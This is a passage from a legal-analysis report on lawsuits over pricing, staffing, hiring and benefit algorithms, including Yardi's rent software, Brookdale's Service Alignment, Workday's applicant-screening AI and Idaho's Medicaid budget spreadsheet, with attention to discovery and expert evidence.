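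| Did landlords agree to follow it? | No | Messages between landlords, depositions |

The first phase of discovery in *Mach* concerned only the use of data. This probably hurt the renters when they later argued that the landlords had jointly decided to adopt Revenue IQ, because most of the evidence for that would have been in the landlords' files. A plaintiff who agrees to phased discovery risks having to defend the rest of her case before she has investigated it if the first question is decided against her.

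There is a good argument for letting her take that risk. Discovery from dozens of landlords is expensive, and most of it would have been wasted if the renters had no other theory. The complaint centered on data sharing, so Yardi could reasonably expect to win once it had shown that the sharing didn't happen.

### The federal case in Washington

McKenna Duffy, a renter in Washington State, filed *Duffy v. Yardi* in federal court in Seattle in September 2023, five months before *Mach*. She too alleged that landlords used Yardi's program to exchange private information and raise rents. *Yardi Ordered To Provide Info On Apartment Pricing Algorithm* (Dreid, 2024) reports that a federal judge ordered Yardi in April 2024 to give renters the names of those who had been using the program.

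Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss *Duffy* in December 2024, relying partly on Yardi's marketing. In passages that Holland & Knight (2024) quote, he noted that Yardi had advertised the program as a way to increase rents, and reasoned that it would work as advertised only if every landlord supplied confidential data. Ten months later, Markman had the experts' findings about the code. He observed that Yardi boasted in its marketing about raising rents but never suggested that it shared one customer's data with another. Lasnik's inference was reasonable because he had to assume the allegations were true, but it shows how easily an outsider can misjudge a program from its advertising.

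Lasnik also accepted that renters could prove a conspiracy without a direct agreement among the landlords. As Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) explains, he saw Yardi's offer as an invitation to trade private data for higher rents, which each landlord accepted by signing up. He thought the renters had plausibly alleged that landlords knew the arrangement would benefit them only if their competitors joined too. He treated the claims as per se price fixing.

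The landlord FPI Management, a defendant in both cases, agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle the claims against it in *Duffy*. Law360's chronology of the case, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*, recorded the agreement on September 29, 2025. Markman ruled for Yardi a week later, so FPI might have paid less if it had waited.

In November 2025, Yardi asked Lasnik for summary judgment, relying on the same source code evidence as in California (Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion*). The renters answered that they needed more discovery, and Yardi objected that they hadn't identified what else they might look for (Dixon, 2026, *Yardi Urges No More Discovery In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*).

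By early March, the renters wanted to know how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents, according to *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026). If an employee had urged a landlord to hold out for $2,500 when the program recommended $2,400, the evidence would be in emails, call notes or someone's memory, not in the source code.

On March 30, 2026, Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state landlords from the case because they had not aimed their conduct at Washington, Multifamily Dive reported. The ruling did not concern how Revenue IQ works, but it makes discovery harder. The renters can send requests for production only to parties in the lawsuit, so they would have to subpoena the ten companies for documents, and disputes over those subpoenas may go to courts elsewhere.

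On October 13, 2026, Lasnik largely denied Yardi's motion for summary judgment and said the renters could pursue discovery from landlords. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* describes the ruling as allowing more factfinding before the court definitively resolves the arguments.

### Why the two courts reached different results

The judges probably didn't disagree about what the code does. Yardi gave both of them the same evidence, and Lasnik could accept all of it and still want to know what the landlords had done.

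The two judges seem to differ somewhat on the law. Markman let *Mach* go ahead on grounds similar to Lasnik's, but he later required evidence that the landlords had agreed among themselves to give Yardi their data. He would not extend the invitation theory to landlords who had merely bought the same program. Lasnik left more room for that theory in his 2024 ruling, although he too assumed that the landlords were supplying private data.

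But the law can't easily explain the whole difference. Lasnik has to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson*, while Markman, a state judge applying California law, was free to disagree with it. That alone should have given Yardi a better chance in Seattle.

The most likely explanation is therefore how complete the record was. Markman decided the case on evidence from a first phase that both sides had agreed to, and his order mentions no request from the renters to wait for more. In *Duffy*, the renters did ask, and Lasnik let them question the people whose motives could not be learned from the code. He may still rule for Yardi if the landlords' files show only ordinary decisions to buy useful software.

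### Newer law on pricing software

In July 2026, another federal appeals court made it easier for plaintiffs in such cases to reach discovery. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a suit over Rainmaker, a program that Atlantic City casino hotels used to price rooms. Cendyn, the company in *Gibson*, supplies the program. According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026), the court let the case proceed although the plaintiffs could not yet describe exactly how the program worked.

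Those plaintiffs allege that Rainmaker used competing hotels' current private data, that hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations, and that staff needed special permission to override it. Reading the code could confirm or refute the first allegation, as it did for Yardi. The acceptance rate would have to come from usage records, and the hotels' rules and employees would show how hard it was to get permission.

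California has also amended the Cartwright Act since Markman's ruling. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, the new provisions on pricing algorithms do not distinguish public from nonpublic data and make it easier for plaintiffs to get past a motion to dismiss. A software company in Yardi's position would therefore gain less from proving that it used only public rents, including any that its agents had collected by posing as renters. The outcome would depend more on whether the landlords had conspired, and the best evidence of that is in the landlords' files.

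## Staffing software in assisted living

Yardi's source code showed whose records its program used, but not how closely landlords followed its advice. How people used a program was also the main issue in lawsuits over staffing at assisted-living homes, where older people get meals, housekeeping and help with bathing, medicine and similar needs. Brookdale Senior Living, the largest US operator, uses a program called Service Alignment to calculate how many caregivers each home needs. Residents who sued the company in California got enough data to simulate the work in six homes, and their expert found that the homes had far too few staff. The judge still refused to let residents bring their staffing claims as a class, partly because Brookdale's managers had some freedom to depart from the program's figures.

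### From an assessment to a number of aides

The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) traces the system to Alterra Healthcare, a chain that became part of Brookdale through mergers. About two decades ago, executives timed caregivers with stopwatches as they made beds and changed soiled briefs, and fed the times into a program. Brookdale extended it to all its homes between 2013 and 2016. It works roughly like this:

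1. Staff assess each resident and list the tasks she needs help with.
2. The program gives each task a standard number of minutes.
3. It adds up the minutes for all residents on each shift.
4. It converts the total into a number of caregivers.

Suppose 24 residents of a home need help with a shower during the day shift, and all other care takes 1,440 minutes. The program allows 20 minutes per shower, as the Post reports it did at a home near Fort Worth. If each aide works 480 minutes, ignoring breaks, the shift needs four aides. Former managers told the Post that a shower can take two or three times as long for someone with dementia, who may not recognize the caregiver and may refuse to undress. If all 24 residents have dementia and each shower takes 40 minutes, the shift needs five aides.

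| | 20-minute showers | 40-minute showers |
|---|---|---|
| Showers | 480 minutes | 960 minutes |
| Other care | 1,440 minutes | 1,440 minutes |
| Total | 1,920 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Aides needed | 4 | 5 |

If the manager schedules four aides and the showers take 40 minutes, eight hours of work won't get done. The aides will have to skip some showers or take the time from something else.

An expert who read the code for this calculation would find little besides multiplication and addition. The list of task times matters much more, as does what happens to a manager who schedules more aides than the software calls for.

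### What the California residents obtained

Stacia Stiner and other residents filed *Stiner v. Brookdale* in federal court in California in July 2017. They complained about inaccessible bathrooms, evacuation plans, rules for wheelchair users on Brookdale's buses, and staffing. On staffing, they wanted Brookdale to change its policies to accommodate residents' disabilities. They also wanted money because, they said, the company had promised to assess and meet their needs but hadn't disclosed that it often lacked the staff to do so.

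The two sides first fought over whether the case should go ahead and whether some residents had to use private arbitration instead, and discovery did not open until March 2019. Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Reasonable Attorneys' Fees* (2025), filed by the residents' lawyers, reports 3.3 million pages from Brookdale and others, and 61 days of depositions. The lawyers also worked on 44 letters to the court about discovery disputes, and the court resolved 25 of these at least partly in the residents' favor. They report more than 49,000 hours of work and nearly $3.9 million in expenses. These figures cover the whole lawsuit, including the claims about buildings and buses.

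### Simulating a shift

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stiner v Brookdale Order re Class Certification* (2023) describes how the residents' experts used this material to compare the work in six homes with the staff available to do it. Cristina Flores, a nurse with a doctorate in health policy, added up the time that each day's promised services required and compared it with the hours that staff worked. She called this a "simple math analysis" and concluded that all six homes were chronically understaffed.

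Dale Schroyer, a systems engineer, used discrete-event simulation, which plays out a process one event at a time. In a simulated shift, a resident might need help to the toilet at 7:10, and an aide would walk over from another room while anyone else who called waited. Schroyer put Brookdale's records and floor plans into the model and ran more than 1.3 million tests, an average of over 210,000 per home. The tests covered every day in a three-year period for which Brookdale had produced complete or nearly complete data. He found an average daily staffing shortfall of 41.5%. If that is a share of the hours needed, the homes had about six of every ten staff hours they needed.

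Brookdale objected that Flores had misread its data and ignored the time caregivers save by combining tasks or helping several residents at once. It said Schroyer had relied on unverified assumptions and skipped important checks of his model. It also said both experts had counted only certain hourly workers and left out the effects of the pandemic. Its own experts included Sheldon Jacobson, an engineering professor who has taught this kind of simulation.

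Some of these objections could matter a lot. For example, if one aide can watch three residents at lunch, counting that time three times exaggerates the shortage. But such time savings would have to be very large to account for the whole 41.5% gap. Judge Haywood Gilliam admitted all these experts' evidence, reasoning that the objections affected how much weight it deserved. He did not decide whether the simulation was right, and evidence from six selected homes can't establish what happened at all 89 that Brookdale had in California.

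In another lawsuit, in Tennessee, experts compared staffing with a legal minimum instead of arguing about task times. According to the Post, Brookdale provided time sheets for seven homes in North Carolina, which sets a minimum number of care staff. The residents' expert found that every home fell below the minimum in at least 10% of shifts from 2016 to 2022, and that four did so in at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that this left out people such as cooks, who clocked in under another department but helped with care when they had time. The method also works only in the 13 states that have a minimum. The residents had asked for class certification by the time the Post published its article in April 2024.

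### Why the staffing classes failed in California

In March 2023, Gilliam refused to certify either staffing class. He thought the disability claim would require a court to examine how each home was staffed and what each resident needed. For the consumer claim, he found no evidence that every resident had overpaid. The residents' economist, Patrick Kennedy, had assumed this and used Schroyer's shortfalls to estimate how much they overpaid.

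Judge Gilliam also doubted that the homes had a common staffing model. Brookdale pointed out that the shortages Flores calculated varied widely from home to home, and argued that Service Alignment therefore couldn't be determining how many people worked at each one. Gilliam accepted this, especially since Brookdale had evidence that the homes' directors could still use their own judgment on staffing.

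The variation is weaker evidence than he suggested, because shortages could be uneven even if every manager strictly followed the same formula. If the program allowed 20 minutes for a shower that took 40, homes with many dementia patients would be badly short of staff, while others might be barely affected.

The evidence about managers' discretion is harder to answer, but the residents' lawyers tried to in Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Petition for Permission to Appeal Under Rule 23(f)* (2023). Citing internal documents and testimony, they told the appeals court that Brookdale calculated labor "benchmarks" for every home with the same formula, that the formula used the wrong task times, and that all managers had to staff to the benchmarks. They also counted 634 citations related to understaffing that state regulators had issued to 69 of the California homes, which didn't depend on Brookdale's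 files.

### The same experts against Sunrise

Residents of a rival chain, Sunrise Senior Living, did better with a similar case. They sued in June 2017, according to Truth in Advertising's *Sunrise Senior Living*. The complaint, as quoted in *June 2017 Fraud Class Action Against Sunrise Senior Living*, alleged that Sunrise based staffing on labor budgets that stayed fixed during the year even when residents' assessed needs rose. The Post later reported that Sunrise had told all its homes in 2016 to follow a staffing formula. Both accounts could be true, since a company can calculate how many aides it needs and then limit what managers may spend.

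The Sunrise residents also relied on Flores, Schroyer and Kennedy, according to Midpage's *Audrey Heredia v. Sunrise Senior*. In *Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living, LLC* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California declined to exclude their evidence and certified a class. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in August 2023.

The different results in the two cases probably have more to do with law than with software. The Sunrise residents argued that they had paid for a service with a hidden defect, so they had lost money even if they got their care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told the appeals court that this amounted to suing over "a mere risk of a risk of injury". Gilliam had similar doubts about the theory, though he acknowledged that the Sunrise appeal might force him to reconsider. That October, the Brookdale residents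 asked to try again with two narrower consumer classes, but he turned them down in February 2024.

Sunrise settled its case, and Law360's *Audrey Heredia et al v. Sunrise Senior Living LLC* reports that a judge gave preliminary approval to the $18.2 million settlement in August 2024. As with RealPage's settlements, there was no trial at which anyone had to explain the formula in public.

### What managers said and what the emails showed

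The Post interviewed more than 35 current and former Brookdale employees and read court records and internal documents. Managers had repeatedly told executives that the program underestimated the work. At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, it recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings. At a home in Chicago with very small elevators, it didn't allow enough time to take residents to dinner.

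As Brookdale was moving about 500 newly acquired homes onto Service Alignment, Kelly Rubin, a senior director who oversaw the system, warned regional managers in an email that the program would probably show that some homes needed more staff. She wrote that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, whatever the program showed.

Rubin told the Post that she had expected increases because Brookdale tended to have higher staffing levels than the homes it had bought. She said she meant her message to help managers evaluate the program's guidance and adjust it to residents' actual needs.

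Former employees said that managers who scheduled more people than the program's recommended number had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who did so repeatedly could lose part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this inaccurate but didn't elaborate. Patricia McNeal, who ran a home in Jacksonville, Florida, during the pandemic, scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without approval, and Brookdale fired her. The company also disputes her account.

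But some managers got exceptions. Brookdale sent someone to Chicago to time the elevator trips and then restored the home's earlier staffing level. The company describes Service Alignment as a resource that managers can adapt to their buildings and residents. It also said the program didn't dictate staffing maximums, according to an article reposted by NASGA (2025), an advocacy blog. This statement is hard to reconcile with Rubin's email, although her limit applied to the switch to the new system and may not have lasted.

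The exceptions support Brookdale's claim that the program was only advice, but the penalties, if former employees described them correctly, suggest that managers had little discretion in practice. The best evidence of how much they had would be records of how often they exceeded the recommended hours and what happened to them afterward.

The Post also reported that Brookdale's chief executive at the time, Andrew Smith, told financial analysts in 2013 that one of the system's main goals was "to make sure that we don't over-staff". The assessments could also raise revenue, because managers were supposed to reassess residents who regularly needed extra time and might then charge them more. At one home, Brookdale charged people with special cognitive or psychological needs an extra $468 to $703 a month. The program allotted them an average of about 14 more minutes of care a day, so they paid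 roughly $67 to $100 per hour of extra care.

The Post could have reported much of this without any lawsuit, but not the internal emails or the analyses of company data:

| Evidence | How the public got it |
|---|---|
| Stopwatch studies and rollout | Interviews and calls with analysts |
| Smith's remark about overstaffing | Call with analysts |
| Penalties for exceeding the program's figure | Former employees |
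| Rubin's limit on extra staff | Email in a court record |
| Staff complaints to an internal tip line | Notes in a court record |
| Shortfalls in North Carolina | Time sheets provided in the Tennessee suit |
| Simulated shortfall in California | Expert evidence in *Stiner* |

### The settlement and the missing formula

Brookdale settled *Stiner* weeks before the first of three planned trials was due to start in January 2025, and Gilliam approved the agreement in October 2025. The company must renovate three homes and let wheelchair users stay in their chairs on its buses. The staffing terms are much more modest. According to Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, Brookdale must use clearer language about staffing at two homes, San Ramon and Scotts Valley, and give the residents' lawyers information about staffing there for two years.

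In their fee motion, the lawyers describe the new wording as a disclosure that Brookdale makes no promises about staffing levels. This may help a family choose a home, but it doesn't increase staffing. The reports cover whether staffing fell below Brookdale's own benchmarks. If a benchmark assumes a shower takes 20 minutes when it actually takes 40, a home could meet the benchmark every day and still be short of staff.

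Little about the formula itself is public. Press reports and the lawyers' filings give a few of the task times, but not the full list or the adjustments that Brookdale says it makes for each building. One reason is that Brookdale's motions to exclude Flores and Schroyer were at first completely blacked out on the public docket, and the court released its class ruling with redactions, though a public database now lists the *Unredacted Order Granting In Part And Denying In Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2023). Another is that Gilliam never had to decide whether the task times were accurate, because he rejected the classes on other grounds. A Senate committee questioned Brookdale, Sunrise and a third chain, Atria, after the Post's earlier reporting on assisted living, but it declined to publish their answers.

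## Workday's applicant screening and access to its bias tests

Brookdale owned its staffing formula and also ran the homes that used it, so residents could seek both kinds of evidence from one defendant. With hiring software, the vendor and the employer usually each hold part of that evidence. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and manage job applications, and some features use AI to rate how well an applicant fits a job. Employers choose whether to turn those features on, and they know whom they interviewed and hired. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers who allege that the software is discriminatory have struggled to get the records they need from either Workday or the employers.

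### Mobley's rejections and the agent ruling

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening, and that all of them turned him down. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Columbus radio station BIN 1230. Because of that speed, the plaintiffs question whether software rejected them before anyone read their applications. It may have, but an employer's own simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required license, would work just as fast without AI.

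The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that more than 356 million applications went through the program in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Since most applications fail, even a record as bad as Mobley's can't by itself show that the software is biased.

The jobs were at other companies, so Mobley also had to explain why Workday should be liable. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that in 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Her reason was that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the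 oldest. A company whose software did no more than that spreadsheet would not be liable as an agent.

Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining theory is disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The plaintiffs must identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. They don't have to prove what Workday wanted the software to do. The case therefore depends less on design documents than the UnitedHealth case did, and much more on data about applicants.

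Federal agencies are unlikely to collect that data for them. In April 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still rely on disparate impact.

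### Workday's sworn answers about its scores

Workday described one feature, Candidate Skills Match, in its answers to interrogatories. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes them. If an employer turns the feature on, it works like this:

1. The AI extracts skills from the employer's job posting.
2. It extracts skills from the application or resume.
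3. It determines how well the two match.
4. It reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score".

These answers don't explain how the program recognizes a skill or what separates "good" from "fair". Age could affect the result at either point. For example, a 58-year-old accountant might list software that employers no longer mention in job postings and get a lower score than a younger colleague who does the same work.

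Citing the same answers, Workday argued that it doesn't "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" an applicant's likelihood of success. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation, even if the software never rejected anyone automatically.

The lawsuit now covers two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, which Workday acquired when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so the AI may learn to prefer people like those already hired. Workday denies this.

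### Finding out who belongs in the lawsuit

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which resembles a class action except that people must opt in. People aged 40 and over can join if they applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and its AI rated or screened them but did not recommend them. Applicants can't see their scores, so they can't tell whether they qualify.

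Workday wanted Lin to demand more evidence at this stage because discovery had already begun. She refused, partly because that would let companies withhold important material until they had won the early ruling. Workday also warned that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to deny notice to the people affected.

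In July 2025, the judge expanded the collective action to include people whose applications the HiredScore features had processed and ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features, HR Dive reported. Workday had objected that it deployed HiredScore only after Mobley sued, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025).

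Workday also objected to showing applicants a list of all its customers, and Lin accepted that this could harm the company. In August, the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) proposed that applicants themselves type in the names of employers. An outside administrator would check those names against Workday's list of employers that had used the AI features. The lawyers would then ask the employers how the software had rated each person who opted in. More than 15,000 people have opted in.

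### What the court made Workday produce

The plaintiffs asked for demographic data on the people whose records Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday said that no such data existed. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery in the case, accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), issued three days after the collective was certified. Workday's answer is puzzling because a bias test has to compare demographic groups. Workday may have estimated people's groups, perhaps from their names, or its lawyers may have used other data for their tests.

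Beeler asked for further arguments on Workday's internal audits and its customers' applicant data. She did not rule on requests about how Workday developed its services and how customers used them, because the lawyers disagreed about whether they had already discussed those requests.

The plaintiffs' lawyers never filed the arguments Beeler wanted. Lin wrote in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They received a customer list on October 7, 2025, but had not subpoenaed any outside company by January. They also appeared to have waited months to download whole volumes of documents they had received from Workday. Workday was also still producing documents, and the plaintiffs said it had given them its list of privileged material only days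 earlier. Lin postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for seeking class certification but questioned whether their lawyers could represent so many people without help from other lawyers.

On May 29, 2026, Beeler refused to make Workday produce the bias tests or the applicant data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She did order it to hand over its EEO-1 reports, which the EEOC requires, and its records for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler thought these documents could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

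The EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for applicant data. They count a company's employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity, but they omit age and rejected applicants.

Neither of Beeler's orders decided whether the plaintiffs could have the source code or training data for the matching features. Experts can calculate a disparity from the scores without either one. The code and training data would be more useful for explaining why older applicants scored lower, if they did.

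### Why the bias tests stayed private

An in-house lawyer at Workday swore that the company's lawyers had directed the tests, chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Only people who needed the material for that purpose could see it. Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege covered the test data, the testing code and the results.

According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, the plaintiffs argued that data scientists had written the code and that regulations had determined what to test. The plaintiffs also cited *Upjohn v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case, for the rule that privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Beeler agreed with the rule but found a 2004 Georgia case more relevant. That court had held that raw data weren't privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile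 and how to analyze them could be, because they might reveal the lawyer's thinking.

That reasoning applies better to the choice of data than to the results. If Workday's lawyers had tested only applications for sales jobs, for example, their choice might reveal that they were worried about those jobs. But a finding that the software rated 40% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones highly would reveal much more about the software than about the lawyers. The best counterargument is that companies might stop asking their lawyers to look for bias if plaintiffs could get the results.

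The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege. Its public "AI Fact Sheet" mentioned bias testing, and it had shown Spotlight test data from 2023 to an outside auditor. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. On June 24, Lin let the ruling stand and called it "well-reasoned".

The privilege also makes it harder for Workday to tell a jury that its tests found no bias. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites favorable results in its defense. A company would also have more trouble withholding tests that it ran for business reasons or for compliance with rules such as New York City's bias-audit law.

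Favro notes in *AI Governance* that Beeler considered the bias tests relevant but "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Data on what happened to real applicants would be better evidence, but her other ruling kept the plaintiffs from getting that data from Workday.

### The evidence that employers hold

Workday hosts applicants' records, but under its contracts the employers own them. The contracts bar Workday from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. When Lin certified the collective, she thought this exception would probably let Workday retrieve what it needed to notify people. A year later, Beeler decided that Workday did not control the data for discovery purposes, because it had no legal right to get the data on demand. The employers could also ask a court to stop Workday from disclosing the data.

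Workday could disclose the records if a court ordered it to, but the court would not do so because Workday had no right to the records without an order. Some employers that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

Employers may still have to comply with subpoenas, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). But the plaintiffs would have to subpoena each employer separately, and each could object on grounds of burden and privacy. UnitedHealth's patients had to deal only with UnitedHealth, which owned the subsidiary that used nH Predict.

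Neither company's records would be enough alone. Suppose a hospital chain uses Candidate Skills Match, and the scores show that nurses over 40 got lower ratings. If the recruiters never looked at the ratings, the ratings didn't keep anyone from getting a job. Or suppose the hospital chain's records show that it interviewed fewer older nurses. The recruiters could have been prejudiced even if the software treated everyone alike, or the younger nurses could have been better qualified for those jobs. To find out whether the ratings kept older nurses from getting interviews, an expert would have to match each nurse's rating with her qualifications and what the recruiter did next.

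### How an expert would compare the ratings

An expert would usually start by comparing selection rates, the share of each group that gets a favorable result. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the hospital chain and the expert counts "strong" and "good" as favorable:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Rated "strong" or "good" | 240 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |

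The four-fifths ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The EEOC's guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines were written for race, sex and ethnic group, not age, but the ratio is calculated the same way for age.

A significance test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. Overall, 360 of the 1,000 applicants got a favorable rating, or 36%. If age made no difference, the gap between the two groups' rates would typically vary by about this much, which statisticians call the standard error:

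√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The actual gap of 10 points is about 3.2 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 800 tries.

The two measures can give different results. With only 60 younger and 40 older applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. With a million applicants in each group, the difference between rates of 36% and 35.8% would be statistically significant even though the ratio is 0.99. The significance test also assumes that applications are independent, which is a problem when one person has sent hundreds of them.

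Each step of this comparison, and of the work needed to explain the gap, requires different data:

| Step | Data needed | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Find the applicants whom the software rated | Which employers used each feature, and when | Workday's customer lists and employers' settings |
| Divide them by age | Birth dates, or clues such as graduation years | Employers' application records |
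| Calculate the selection rates | Each applicant's rating | Workday can look it up with the employer's consent |
| See whether ratings affected hiring | Interviews, rejections and offers | Employers' records |
| Look for other explanations | Qualifications, job requirements and how the model works | Employers and Workday |

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data produced in discovery don't include it. Without ages or a substitute, the expert can't fill in the two columns of the first table, however many ratings the plaintiffs obtain. In 2025, Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age. That would work for most people, but it would misclassify those who finished school late and wouldn't help with resumes that leave out the dates.

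### Workday's position and the hearing in 2027

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. They allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and it says each one decides which features to enable, how to configure them and whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

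A similar argument helped Brookdale, whose managers had some freedom to depart from the staffing program. In 2025, Lin thought a court could assess the software's overall effect on older applicants regardless of how much weight each employer gave it. But she was mainly assessing allegations then, and now she must look more closely at the evidence.

Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who opted in. The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, and their lawyers wasted months in which they could have subpoenaed employers. But Workday's contracts and Beeler's ruling made the evidence hard to get, so its absence is little indication of whether the software is fair.

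Workday points out that, of the employers the plaintiffs described in their declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been turned down everywhere. An expert with the right records could make a much better comparison by checking whether older applicants fared worse relative to younger ones at employers that used the features than at employers that didn't.

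Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley sued. If she breaks up the collective, each of the 15,000 people who joined would have to pursue the age claim individually. Few of them could afford to subpoena an employer and hire a statistician over one job they didn't get.

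## Benefit and teacher-scoring formulas in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston

People whose benefits or jobs depend on a government body are in a stronger position than the job applicants suing Workday, who have no general right to an explanation of how its software rated them. The US Constitution bars the government from taking away someone's property without "due process of law", and courts count Medicaid benefits and many public jobs as property. Due process usually includes reasons detailed enough for the person to challenge the decision, so failing to provide them can itself violate the Constitution.

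### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for home care and other services for about 3,600 Idaho adults with developmental disabilities. They qualify for institutional care but live at home or in the community. Each year the state sets a "budget" for each person, the most it expects to pay for their services. Around 2011, many budgets fell sharply. One man's went from $52,000 to $34,000, as his lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told the US Senate in *AI in Government* (2023).

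Eppink wrote to ask the state how it had calculated the new figures. The state called its formula a trade secret and claimed an exemption from Idaho's public records law. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show the formula to the people who had complained if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused. Their lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began on January 18, 2012 (ACLU of Idaho). Within a few weeks, the court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which was a set of calculations in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

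The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state used it:

1. An assessor interviewed the participant and usually a relative or guardian, and completed two questionnaires about her abilities, behavior and needs.
2. The assessor entered the results in the spreadsheet.
3. The spreadsheet started from a fixed sum, called the constant.
4. It added or subtracted an amount for each answer.

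The constant for a woman the court calls K.C. was $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the other adjustments. An assessor could choose among four levels of help with using the toilet, and "total support" added more than "assistance".

A state employee had derived these amounts with statistical software, using people's assessments and past spending to predict their future spending. But if people with a certain disability had gone without services they needed, the formula could have treated their low spending as normal.

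### What the records and depositions showed

The state had built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010, but most of them were unusable:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly erroneous ones | About 2,200 |
| After removing those with unmatched Medicaid numbers | About 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used to build the formula | 733 |

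One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software also rejected 265 of the remaining 998 records. Nobody at the agency found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the rejected records lacked essential assessment data. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that the state had not used 66% of its sample, but he seems to have counted from the 2,200 records. The state had not used 79% of the original 3,512.

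The state argued that the remaining sample of 733 people was still large enough. That could be true for estimating a fairly simple formula if the missing records resembled the others. But Derrick Snow, the state's own analyst, found far too few records from the region around Caldwell, probably because that region had changed how it kept its database. If care cost more there, the formula would have set budgets too low.

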